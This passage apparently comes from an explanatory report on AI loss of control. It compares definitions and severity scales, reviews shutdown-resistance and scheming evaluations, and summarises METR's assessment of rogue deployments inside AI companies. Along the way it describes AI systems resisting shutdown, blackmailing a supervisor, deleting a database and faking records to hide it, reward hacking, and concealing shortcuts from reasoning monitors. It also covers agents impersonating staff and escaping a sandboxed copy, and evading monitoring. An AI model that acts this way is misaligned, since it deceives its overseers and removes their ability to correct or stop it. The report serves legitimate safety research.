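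- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

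The researchers use "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. The threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in losses, which scores 62. This threshold comes from a 2011 assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which set the losses at which various incidents become national-level events. The figure for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, which the researchers adjusted for inflation.

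Apollo's scale uses the highest economic threshold from that assessment. The threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, earthquakes and floods was $100 million, or about $140 million after the same adjustment. If an agent with access to infrastructure caused a $500 million blackout, Apollo's scale would class the event as a deviation, although the government's assessment would have treated a cyberattack with the same losses as a national-level event.

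Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries as aids to intuition rather than exact lines. The upper boundary is only illustrative because they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe. They suggest that measures of health or wellbeing might work better than money, and they acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 scenarios because its cost is easy to calculate. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcomes are too uncertain to price, so the scale is of little use for grading passive loss of control.

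The most serious limit is that the graph contains no separate information about persistence, or how hard an event would be to stop. The scenarios included so little detail about this that the researchers used the same dollar figure to score each scenario's severity and persistence.

There is also reason to doubt their conclusion that the term does not apply to events below $1.4 billion. They base it on the fact that none of the 12 scenarios falls there, but small events may be missing only because people who write scenarios about future AI have little reason to describe something as minor as a deleted file. No scenario falls between $1.4 billion and $30 billion either, so the same evidence would fit a threshold of $10 billion equally well.

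### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

Apollo's scale grades the damage an event does, while *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades the signs that might precede such an event. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published the report in February. The report defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent or contain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state.

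The method comes from military intelligence, where analysts during the Cold War watched for preparations such as troop deployments. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it. The report lists seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- deception
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable users
- self-preservation, including hiding errors to avoid correction
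- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal, like the agent that had learned to go to the coin's old location
- drift, in which a system's alignment gradually weakens after release.

The indications then determine one of five warning levels above a baseline.

| Level | Evidence that triggers it |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
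| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
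| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale, or a system that has autonomously pursued misaligned objectives with effects that spread across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say what the current level is, but they cite incidents in real use that rule out levels 0 and 1 under their own criteria.

One of those incidents shows how hard the levels are to apply. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. They connect this behaviour, and a similar case from a test of GPT-4, with deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in one case, with concealment and measurable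 harm, point to level 4, but a single case cannot qualify if that level also requires widespread incidents. Either reading is possible because the schema joins its conditions with semicolons and "and/or". It also gives no number for "widespread" or "isolated".

Stix and colleagues class the same incident as a deviation because the damage was limited and easy to contain. The two classifications are compatible, because an incident that does little damage can still show that an agent will mislead the people trying to repair its mistake. Stix and colleagues also accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse incidents.

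The warning levels rise only when someone finds evidence. This weakness matters particularly for subversion, because an agent that successfully hides its behaviour does not raise the level. The report acknowledges the related problem that by level 4 the systems concerned may already be in use at scale, with too little time between detection and containment.

### One event under each definition

Suppose the report-writing agent disables its activity log at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m. an administrator notices that the log has no new entries, stops the agent, restores the log and checks the machine. The agent did nothing else wrong, and the check costs $2,000 in staff time.

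| Definition | Is it loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, on a plain reading | The agent subverted oversight |
| EU Code | No, although its words alone could cover it | The event had no significant impact on the EU market |
| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | Probably not | Oversight failed, but a catastrophe was not in prospect |
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | No | The administrator regained control quickly and cheaply |
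| Singapore Consensus | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |
| Apollo Research (Stix and colleagues) | No, a deviation | A loss of $2,000 scores 22, far below 62 |
| Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | No, but a warning sign | The operator could still stop and restore the system |

Only the bill clearly counts the missing hour, though several of the others give reason to take it seriously. The EU Code defines a risk, not an event, and lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk. A developer following the Code could therefore treat the missing hour as evidence about its model. Under the warning levels, an isolated incident in real use is enough for level 2. If the agent had also told the administrator that the log was running, the case would combine scheming with deception and could justify level 3.

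RAND's answer depends on where the agent works. In a power grid's control room, the same hour without a log could have had catastrophic consequences, even if it had none.

Some of the answers reverse if, during the missing hour, the agent also copied itself to a computer outside the company and nobody can find the copy. The copy has done no damage so far, so the cost is still $2,000. But the administrator has lost control of it with no clear path to regaining control, which fits the Singapore Consensus definition. The case also fits the definition from Bengio and colleagues if finding the copy would be impossible or extremely costly.

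The event would still score 22 on Apollo's scale, even though its persistence, in Apollo's sense, would be very high. Apollo acknowledges that people may already be on course for a serious loss of control before any harm appears. Money is a poor measure in such cases because the costs come last.

### Control as setting and getting goals

The definitions compared so far describe how an AI system escapes control or what happens afterwards. Chin and colleagues object that this literature rarely defines control or specifies what people lose. They make the same objection to Apollo's report, which offers axes for grading a loss of control but doesn't define control.

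The objection is a little too sweeping, since the EU Code at least specifies that people should be able to direct, modify and shut down an AI system. The Singapore Consensus defines control in its glossary as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as desired. Both concern control over an AI system, which Chin and colleagues think is too narrow a focus. Their example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry.

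Control in their sense is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and goals that are already certain to come about do not count. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need what the paper calls requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
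- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole and those of the other parts. A company's sales team and its safety team, for instance, cannot work against each other.

People may lose control because they cannot agree on a goal, receive distorted information, react too slowly, or depend on a part of the organization that is pursuing something else. Control also comes in degrees and depends on the person and level being considered, so one group may lose it while another keeps it.

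By this account, the administrator in the example lost control for an hour. One of the administrator's goals was to know what was happening on the machine, and the sensing part of the loop stopped working. The loss was small and at a low level, since the company could still pursue its larger goals. It would have been the same if the disk had filled up and the log had stopped by itself. This illustrates the paper's claim that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI system gains any.

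The claim matters more for systems that never disobey. Suppose a hospital has an AI agent take over ordering medicines, and the staff who used to do the work leave. The agent follows every instruction, and anyone can change its settings or switch it off. Then it starts ordering the wrong quantities, and nobody can correct the fault. The managers can stop it, but then no medicines arrive, because none of the remaining staff know the suppliers or the schedule. Under the EU Code's wording, the managers have kept the ability to shut the model down, but by Chin and colleagues' account they have lost control of the medicine supply, because they lack the capacity to deal with the disturbance.

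This account is also an answer to critics who say that people cannot lose control of advanced AI because they never had it. The hospital could lose its ability to get medicines to patients, which it had before. Chin and colleagues add that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They still consider a system that resists its overseers dangerous, since it could disrupt any of the four requirements.

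The account has no equivalent of Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold for separating trivial failures from disastrous ones, so it treats a full disk, a disabled log and an untraceable copy of an agent all as losses of control. An administrator who finds a gap in the log still needs to know whether the agent caused it before restarting the agent, because freeing disk space would prevent gaps caused by a full disk but not gaps caused by an agent disabling the log.

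## Tests of whether models resist shutdown and monitoring

Researchers try to find out before release whether a model tends to interfere with oversight. They give it a task, introduce a shutdown or a monitor that would hinder the task, and record what the model does over many runs. The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that began publishing them in 2025.

### Palisade's maths problems

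Palisade gave a model a command line and a list of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. To comply, the model had to make that request and leave the remaining problems unsolved. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems.

In the first round, OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown. It still resisted in some runs when Palisade told models at the outset that a shutdown notice might appear and that they should comply with it. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, resisted less often than o3.

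Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade extended the test to thirteen models in a 2026 paper. Thorstad calls the paper the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance and reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. He finds this unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

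When a clearer instruction in the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Schlatter and colleagues then told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task, which lowered the rate only to 67 per cent. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when the strongest wording gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

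### Google DeepMind's explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, the team rebuilt Palisade's test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning after the shutdown notice. The user had given conflicting instructions, to finish maths problems and to comply with the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite being told to in advance, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least save its progress.

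The team then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was facing | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| An instruction that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
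| No advance instruction, but a shutdown that came only after the task | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with Palisade's. DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, so the 93 per cent failure rate in the first row includes runs in which Gemini only tried to submit its answers early. The successful instruction also explained how to comply. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped making requests, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown.

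OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, in tests of 500 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, full compliance is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent over 1,000 runs and up to 0.6 per cent over 500. DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work everywhere and accepts that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

In follow-up work published while DeepMind was preparing its post, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade varied the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt, and some resistance remained. They concluded that resistance can be difficult to eliminate in some leading models. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it was less effective at preventing resistance than DeepMind's wording. DeepMind instead took the behaviour's sensitivity to wording as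 evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation.

DeepMind's team did not test Grok 4, which accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified, so the team's perfect scores do not show that better wording would have stopped Grok 4 from resisting. Thorstad sees a different reason for caution in the fact that one model accounted for most of the resistance, because the results for the other twelve could be taken as evidence against widespread resistance. Thorstad also points out that the dispute concerns a single task in which a model that stayed on could do no significant harm.

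### A survival drive or an unfinished task

DeepMind's results are strong evidence against these models valuing staying on for its own sake. None of the three resisted shutdown, either when it learned that a newer model would replace it or after it finished the maths. A model with that value should have resisted in both cases.

The instrumental argument from Omohundro and Bostrom is harder to test this way because it does not depend on such a value. It predicts resistance when shutdown would stop an agent from reaching a goal, and the models resisted only in that situation. A commenter on DeepMind's post made this objection, suggesting that a model takes into account that staying on would help with its task, but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction to the contrary. On this reading, developers can suppress each unwanted behaviour with a sentence in the prompt, but the reasoning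 behind it remains, and more training on long tasks may strengthen it.

One of the researchers replied that a model might resist because a particular shutdown would stop a particular task, or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself across situations. The researcher thought that the first explanation, together with instruction-following, fully accounted for the results, and no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the second. The commenter answered that the two were the same thing, because a model that reasons further will notice that staying on helps with a wider range of tasks.

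The two sides disagree more about future models than about the experiment. Both expect a clear instruction to work most of the time on present models. DeepMind calls the remaining danger accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and concedes that nobody can be sure they have specified what a model should do in every situation. For example, an analyst who asks the agent for a finished sales report by the evening has given an ambiguous instruction, and few people would think to add that the six o'clock shutdown takes priority.

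### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Soon after Palisade's first results, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticized the wider field of research on AI "scheming". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and its trainers were thrilled when it saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

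Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of AI. Researchers report striking transcripts without saying how often such behaviour would occur by chance, omit control conditions, and seldom state what they would expect to see if a more mundane explanation were true. They also use words such as "scheming" that presuppose a mind with intentions. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a scheming system would need goals that diverge from people's, a tendency to pursue them without instruction, and knowledge of the divergence that leads it to hide what it is doing. It might also need to know that people can retrain it, and might use that knowledge to influence its training.

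Palisade's test supports much less than this. A model that keeps answering maths problems is pursuing a goal the user gave it, and the test does not measure concealment. "Shutdown resistance" describes the result adequately.

Some experiments come closer than others to telling the model to resist oversight. In one that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave models a goal, told them that nothing else mattered, and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. The mundane explanation is that they were following the prompt. Without a version that omits the emphatic wording, researchers can't tell whether the models were obeying instructions or pursuing a goal of their own.

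In the most widely reported example, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers' scenario combined a threat to the model with a way to counter it, which is rare in a real office.

Summerfield and colleagues ask for rigour because they take the risk seriously, and they give several reasons why scheming is possible in principle, including the many human schemes described in training data. Their objection to anecdotes is weaker when the claim is only that a model can do something. A single anecdote cannot establish that a chimpanzee has language, because language is a general ability, but one well-documented run in which a model blackmails somebody does establish that the model can produce blackmail.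 A developer has reason to act on that before anyone has measured how often it happens.

A later real-world case also makes the email scenario look less artificial. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. The case introduces Anthropic's own simulations of models from six developers, which it presents as a search for serious misalignment under controlled conditions. Like the blackmail test, such a search can reveal what models can do, but it is a poor guide to how often they do it.

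### More realistic tests in 2026

Later experiments address some of the criticism by varying the prompt systematically or by making the setting more ordinary. *Gram* (2026) describes an automated method that researchers used to evaluate Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments, each of which gave the model an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", in which a model either pursued its assigned goal too hard or role-played to excess, for example by treating the scenario as fiction and acting the part of a rogue AI.

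In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) tested Gemini models under more realistic conditions, using honeypots, which are traps that offer an agent a chance to misbehave. They built the honeypots from coding tasks in the software that Google's own alignment researchers use, and ran the models as the company would run them internally. Without special prompting, the models did not scheme. When the prompt gave a model a hidden goal or encouraged it to be more goal-directed or more aware of its situation, it sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage.

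Summerfield and colleagues wanted this kind of comparison because it shows what the prompt contributed. The result is reassuring only if nobody writes such prompts, but people who want an agent to work overnight without supervision have an obvious reason to tell it to be persistent and goal-directed.

UK AISI also tests for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where a misaligned assistant could covertly damage safety research. UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage attempts in its work on two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models also refused to help with safety research substantially less often than earlier models did.

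When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. Agents often take over work that another agent or an earlier session began, so a model that sometimes continues sabotage is a problem for a company that runs many agents in sequence, even if the model never starts sabotage itself.

### When a model recognizes the test

AISI says its clean result does not establish how the models would behave in real work, because it tested a limited number of scenarios and the models may have recognized that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

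In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, the team used a second copy of Gemini to search the reasoning from runs in which the model had not complied, and people checked a sample of its judgments. In 33 per cent of those runs, Gemini had raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The share was 89 per cent among the non-compliant runs with an advance instruction to comply. Gemini failed to comply in 16 per cent of the 1,000 runs with that instruction, so it disobeyed without mentioning this possibility in about 18 of them.

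These figures don't show that the suspicion caused the disobedience, because the team gives them only for runs in which Gemini failed to comply. If Gemini voiced the same suspicion just as often when it complied, the suspicion would not explain the disobedience.

Recognition can distort a result in either direction. A model that suspects an evaluation may behave better than usual, or it may treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. Suppose that a model recognizes a share *r* of its test runs, misbehaves at rate *a* in those, and misbehaves at rate *q* in the rest. The measured rate is then

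*m* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

Suppose testers find that a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs. If it recognized 90 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, it misbehaved in 20 per cent of the rest. If it recognized half the runs as tests and misbehaved in 4 per cent of those as a kind of role play, it never misbehaved in the rest. The measured rate is the same in both cases, but the rate that matters for real use is *q*, the rate in runs the model did not recognize as tests.

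Testers can narrow this range by making it rare for models to recognize a test. Krakovna and colleagues found low rates of recognition in their honeypots, and it was usually caused by prompts that encouraged agency rather than by the coding environment. But researchers usually learn about recognition from what a model writes, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### What goes unsaid in written reasoning

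Much of the evidence above and many of developers' monitors depend on models' written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to an exam question. The models often changed their answers because of the hint, but they acknowledged relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

A mistake at Google showed how training can make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, which alone would have looked like a success. But the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed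 these.

The penalty reduced the model's mentions of shortcuts more than its use of them. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training favoured runs in which the reasoning showed no sign of a shortcut. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback is that developers who see a bad plan in the reasoning must find another way to correct the behaviour.

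### Gemini 4 Argon under test

In October 2026, Google released test results for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, but in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses loss of control separately from misuse, and includes a further assessment of specification gaming, cheating and overreach.

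A month later, Argon agents overreached in a test by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company. The company gave about 40 agents an impossible task, obtaining the official answers to questions from the FrontierMath benchmark that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. According to *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the agents began trying to get confidential material from the real website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Google's standard safeguards for outside developers were switched on.

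Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Over the next three hours the agents sent 487 messages, posing in some of them as Epoch AI employees. The next morning, Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI what was happening, and the two organizations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. Some agents worked out that they were using a copy and went back to the real site. Others shared ways around the restrictions with one another.

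These agents recognized that they were in an artificial copy and left it because it could not contain what they had been told to find. Researchers usually worry about a different effect, that a model will behave better when it recognizes an artificial setting.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often Argon would do this in ordinary work, because the task was impossible and the instruction to persist was extreme. Summerfield and colleagues' objection to emphatic prompts applies here too. Yet the harm to Epoch AI did not depend on why the agents acted. The result is also compatible with Google's, because a model that doesn't interfere with its developer's monitors can still exceed its permissions elsewhere.

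The episode also weakens a different safety argument, that models are unable to scheme successfully. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested earlier Gemini models for two abilities that successful scheming seems to need. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about one's own deployment, and stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. They argued that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its inclinations. Developers can therefore use this argument without knowing what a model would choose to do. The argument can fail if a model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, as Summerfield and colleagues describe models doing when told that high scores would prevent their deployment. It also no longer holds once models pass the tests, and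 agents that can tell a copy of a website from the original already have a good deal of situational awareness.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

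*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of tests in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help. Deception and overreach do the most damage in such tasks because nobody is checking each step.

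The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can now stop a commercial release. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. A developer in this position normally wants to retrain the model and test it again, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

When a model passes a test after retraining, the result is harder to interpret than the original failure, because developers may have removed only the signs that their tests detect. The same problem can arise with repairs for emergent misalignment, and Google's accidental penalty had largely that effect. Testing the model on scenarios that were not used in retraining would help to show whether the tendency itself is gone, as would monitors that compare the model's actions with its account of them.

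### From a low rate to behaviour in use

If Gemini models misbehave in 2 to 3 per cent of scenarios that invite sabotage, they are not sabotaging all their work, and a developer can rule out the worst explanations for an odd result. Low rates also help compare models on the same test, provided that the models recognize it as a test about equally often. AISI could detect the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 this way, even though both rates may be far from those in real use.

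Forecasting incidents from such a figure also requires knowing the share of real tasks that resemble the test. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, that one task in a thousand resembles the test, and that the agents misbehave in 2.5 per cent of those. The company should then expect 25 incidents a day. If only one task in a million resembles the test, it should expect one every 40 days. Laboratory tests cannot measure this share because it depends on what people ask agents to do and what those agents can access.

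An agent may also face the same temptation repeatedly. With a 2.5 per cent chance each time, and if the occasions are independent, an agent that meets 50 of them has about a 72 per cent chance of giving in at least once:

1 − 0.975^50 ≈ 0.72

If one of those lapses disables the agent's log, the administrator may not see later ones, and the company's own count of incidents will be too low.

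## An outside assessment of AI agents inside four AI companies

Outsiders rarely know what AI companies ask their newest agents to do or what those agents can access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share some of this information with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May. It covers 16 February to 16 March. METR calls the exercise a pilot. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the aim was to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry.

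### Why METR assessed companies

Most outside assessments examine a single model around the time of its release. But much of the risk from an agent depends on where it runs, including its permissions and the logs people keep. Tests of the model alone don't cover these.

Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often for months, as *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, points out. METR can assess a company at regular intervals whatever its release schedule, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this much more promising for misalignment than one-off reports on single models. Until recently, people could dismiss the risk from internal use because agents were too unreliable to do much harm on their own. Rob Wiblin, who presents 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), thinks that argument now holds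 only if companies also take active countermeasures.

Each company gave METR its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

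### What a rogue deployment is

METR chose to assess one specific event, a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Suppose the report-writing agent learns that its machine will shut down at six, uses the analyst's account to rent a second machine, and starts a copy of itself there to finish the work. If the analyst doesn't know about the copy, it is a rogue deployment, even though it is still working on the analyst's report. A rogue deployment can run entirely on the company's own computers.

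METR then asked what harmful actions agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards (opportunity). A rogue deployment requires all three, so a developer could in principle rule out a rogue deployment by showing that any one of them is missing.

### Means

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents were very good at work where progress could be measured easily and reliably. They completed nearly all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They completed some programs that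 would take a person weeks.

The agents did much worse when they could not try something, see whether it worked and try again. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing across four runs.

A failed attempt to hide from a company's security staff can end an AI agent's whole effort. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. He compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling which were effective. The agents also made obvious mistakes when they tried to act covertly, such as giving incoherent justifications.

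With only 32 strategies, the test can rule out strong but not modest judgement. If the models judged each strategy once as good or bad, a model with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would get about 21 right on average. A model guessing at random would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. Recognizing a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, which supports METR's view that the agents were poor strategists.

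### Motive

The evidence on motive consists mostly of agents cheating at tasks they found difficult. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts. Across the hardest tasks, 16 per cent of the apparently successful runs involved cheating. One agent that had accidentally seen the right answer widened its margin of error so that its result would not look "implausibly tight".

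Another case is less dramatic but closer to a rogue deployment. METR told Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus noted in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output, so it used a free model it found elsewhere on the internet. Agents often have limited computing power, and Wiblin considers this the main reason one might start a rogue deployment, because extra computing power makes it more likely to finish the task and earn approval.

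METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task's bounds, and the highest would cover one that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

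Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That conclusion needs some caution because the list, like the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, reflects only what somebody noticed. METR accepts that companies may have missed much more severe incidents, or not reported them. This is less of a concern for the 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations, because METR had the agents' transcripts.

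The total of 44 also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and listed only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The list doesn't show which company has the worst agents either, since ranking companies by it would mainly penalize Anthropic for publishing more. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two more incidents came from participating companies, which METR does not name.

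METR excluded evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour and gave little weight to staged demonstrations, so its assessment avoids much of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of research on scheming. In the remaining evidence, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

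This motive is narrower than the ones in most stories about rogue AI, and it fits the instrumental argument well. The incidents provide no evidence that an agent would keep a second machine running after finishing its task.

### Opportunity

Google told METR that AI assistance was involved in "almost all work that involves writing code". Agents inside these companies often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and METR was not aware of any company that strictly required people to oversee the agents' actions. Some assets had stronger protection. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, required two people to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

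The main obstacle to a rogue deployment was that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Information from the companies about their models' design showed that the models could not reason through many steps without writing them down. METR checked this by testing the models on four benchmarks without written reasoning. An agent would therefore have to write out any complicated plan in text that a monitor could read.

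The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. That helps, but it does not rule out accidents like Google's misapplied penalty.

METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time. Monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read his notes and brainstorming, but he planned in private, and a model has no equivalent private notebook. Rein estimated that a deeply misaligned Claude would be caught within days or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant.

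Rein's exercise is the most direct evidence on opportunity in the report, but it covered only Anthropic, where an employee had initiated it separately from the wider assessment. For the other three companies, METR relied more on what they told it. Wiblin warns against concluding that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable, since it was simply the first to invite an outsider to look.

### Small deployments and robust ones

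METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, meaning hard for people to find or end. METR judged that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

80,000 Hours leaves out the word "plausibly" when it summarizes METR's conclusion, but the word matters because METR did not report finding a rogue deployment. METR inferred that one was possible from what agents could do, what they had done in other situations and what the safeguards would probably miss. The most severe of the 44 incidents came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would require.

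Starting a deployment and keeping it hidden differ mainly in how many things have to go right. To start one, an agent needs about as much computing power as its user can already obtain, and a gap in the monitoring. To stay hidden, it has to avoid contradicting itself across transcripts, billing records and cloud logs for as long as anyone is looking. Suppose that this takes 200 decisions, that the agent gets each right 99 per cent of the time, and that any mistake exposes it:

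0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

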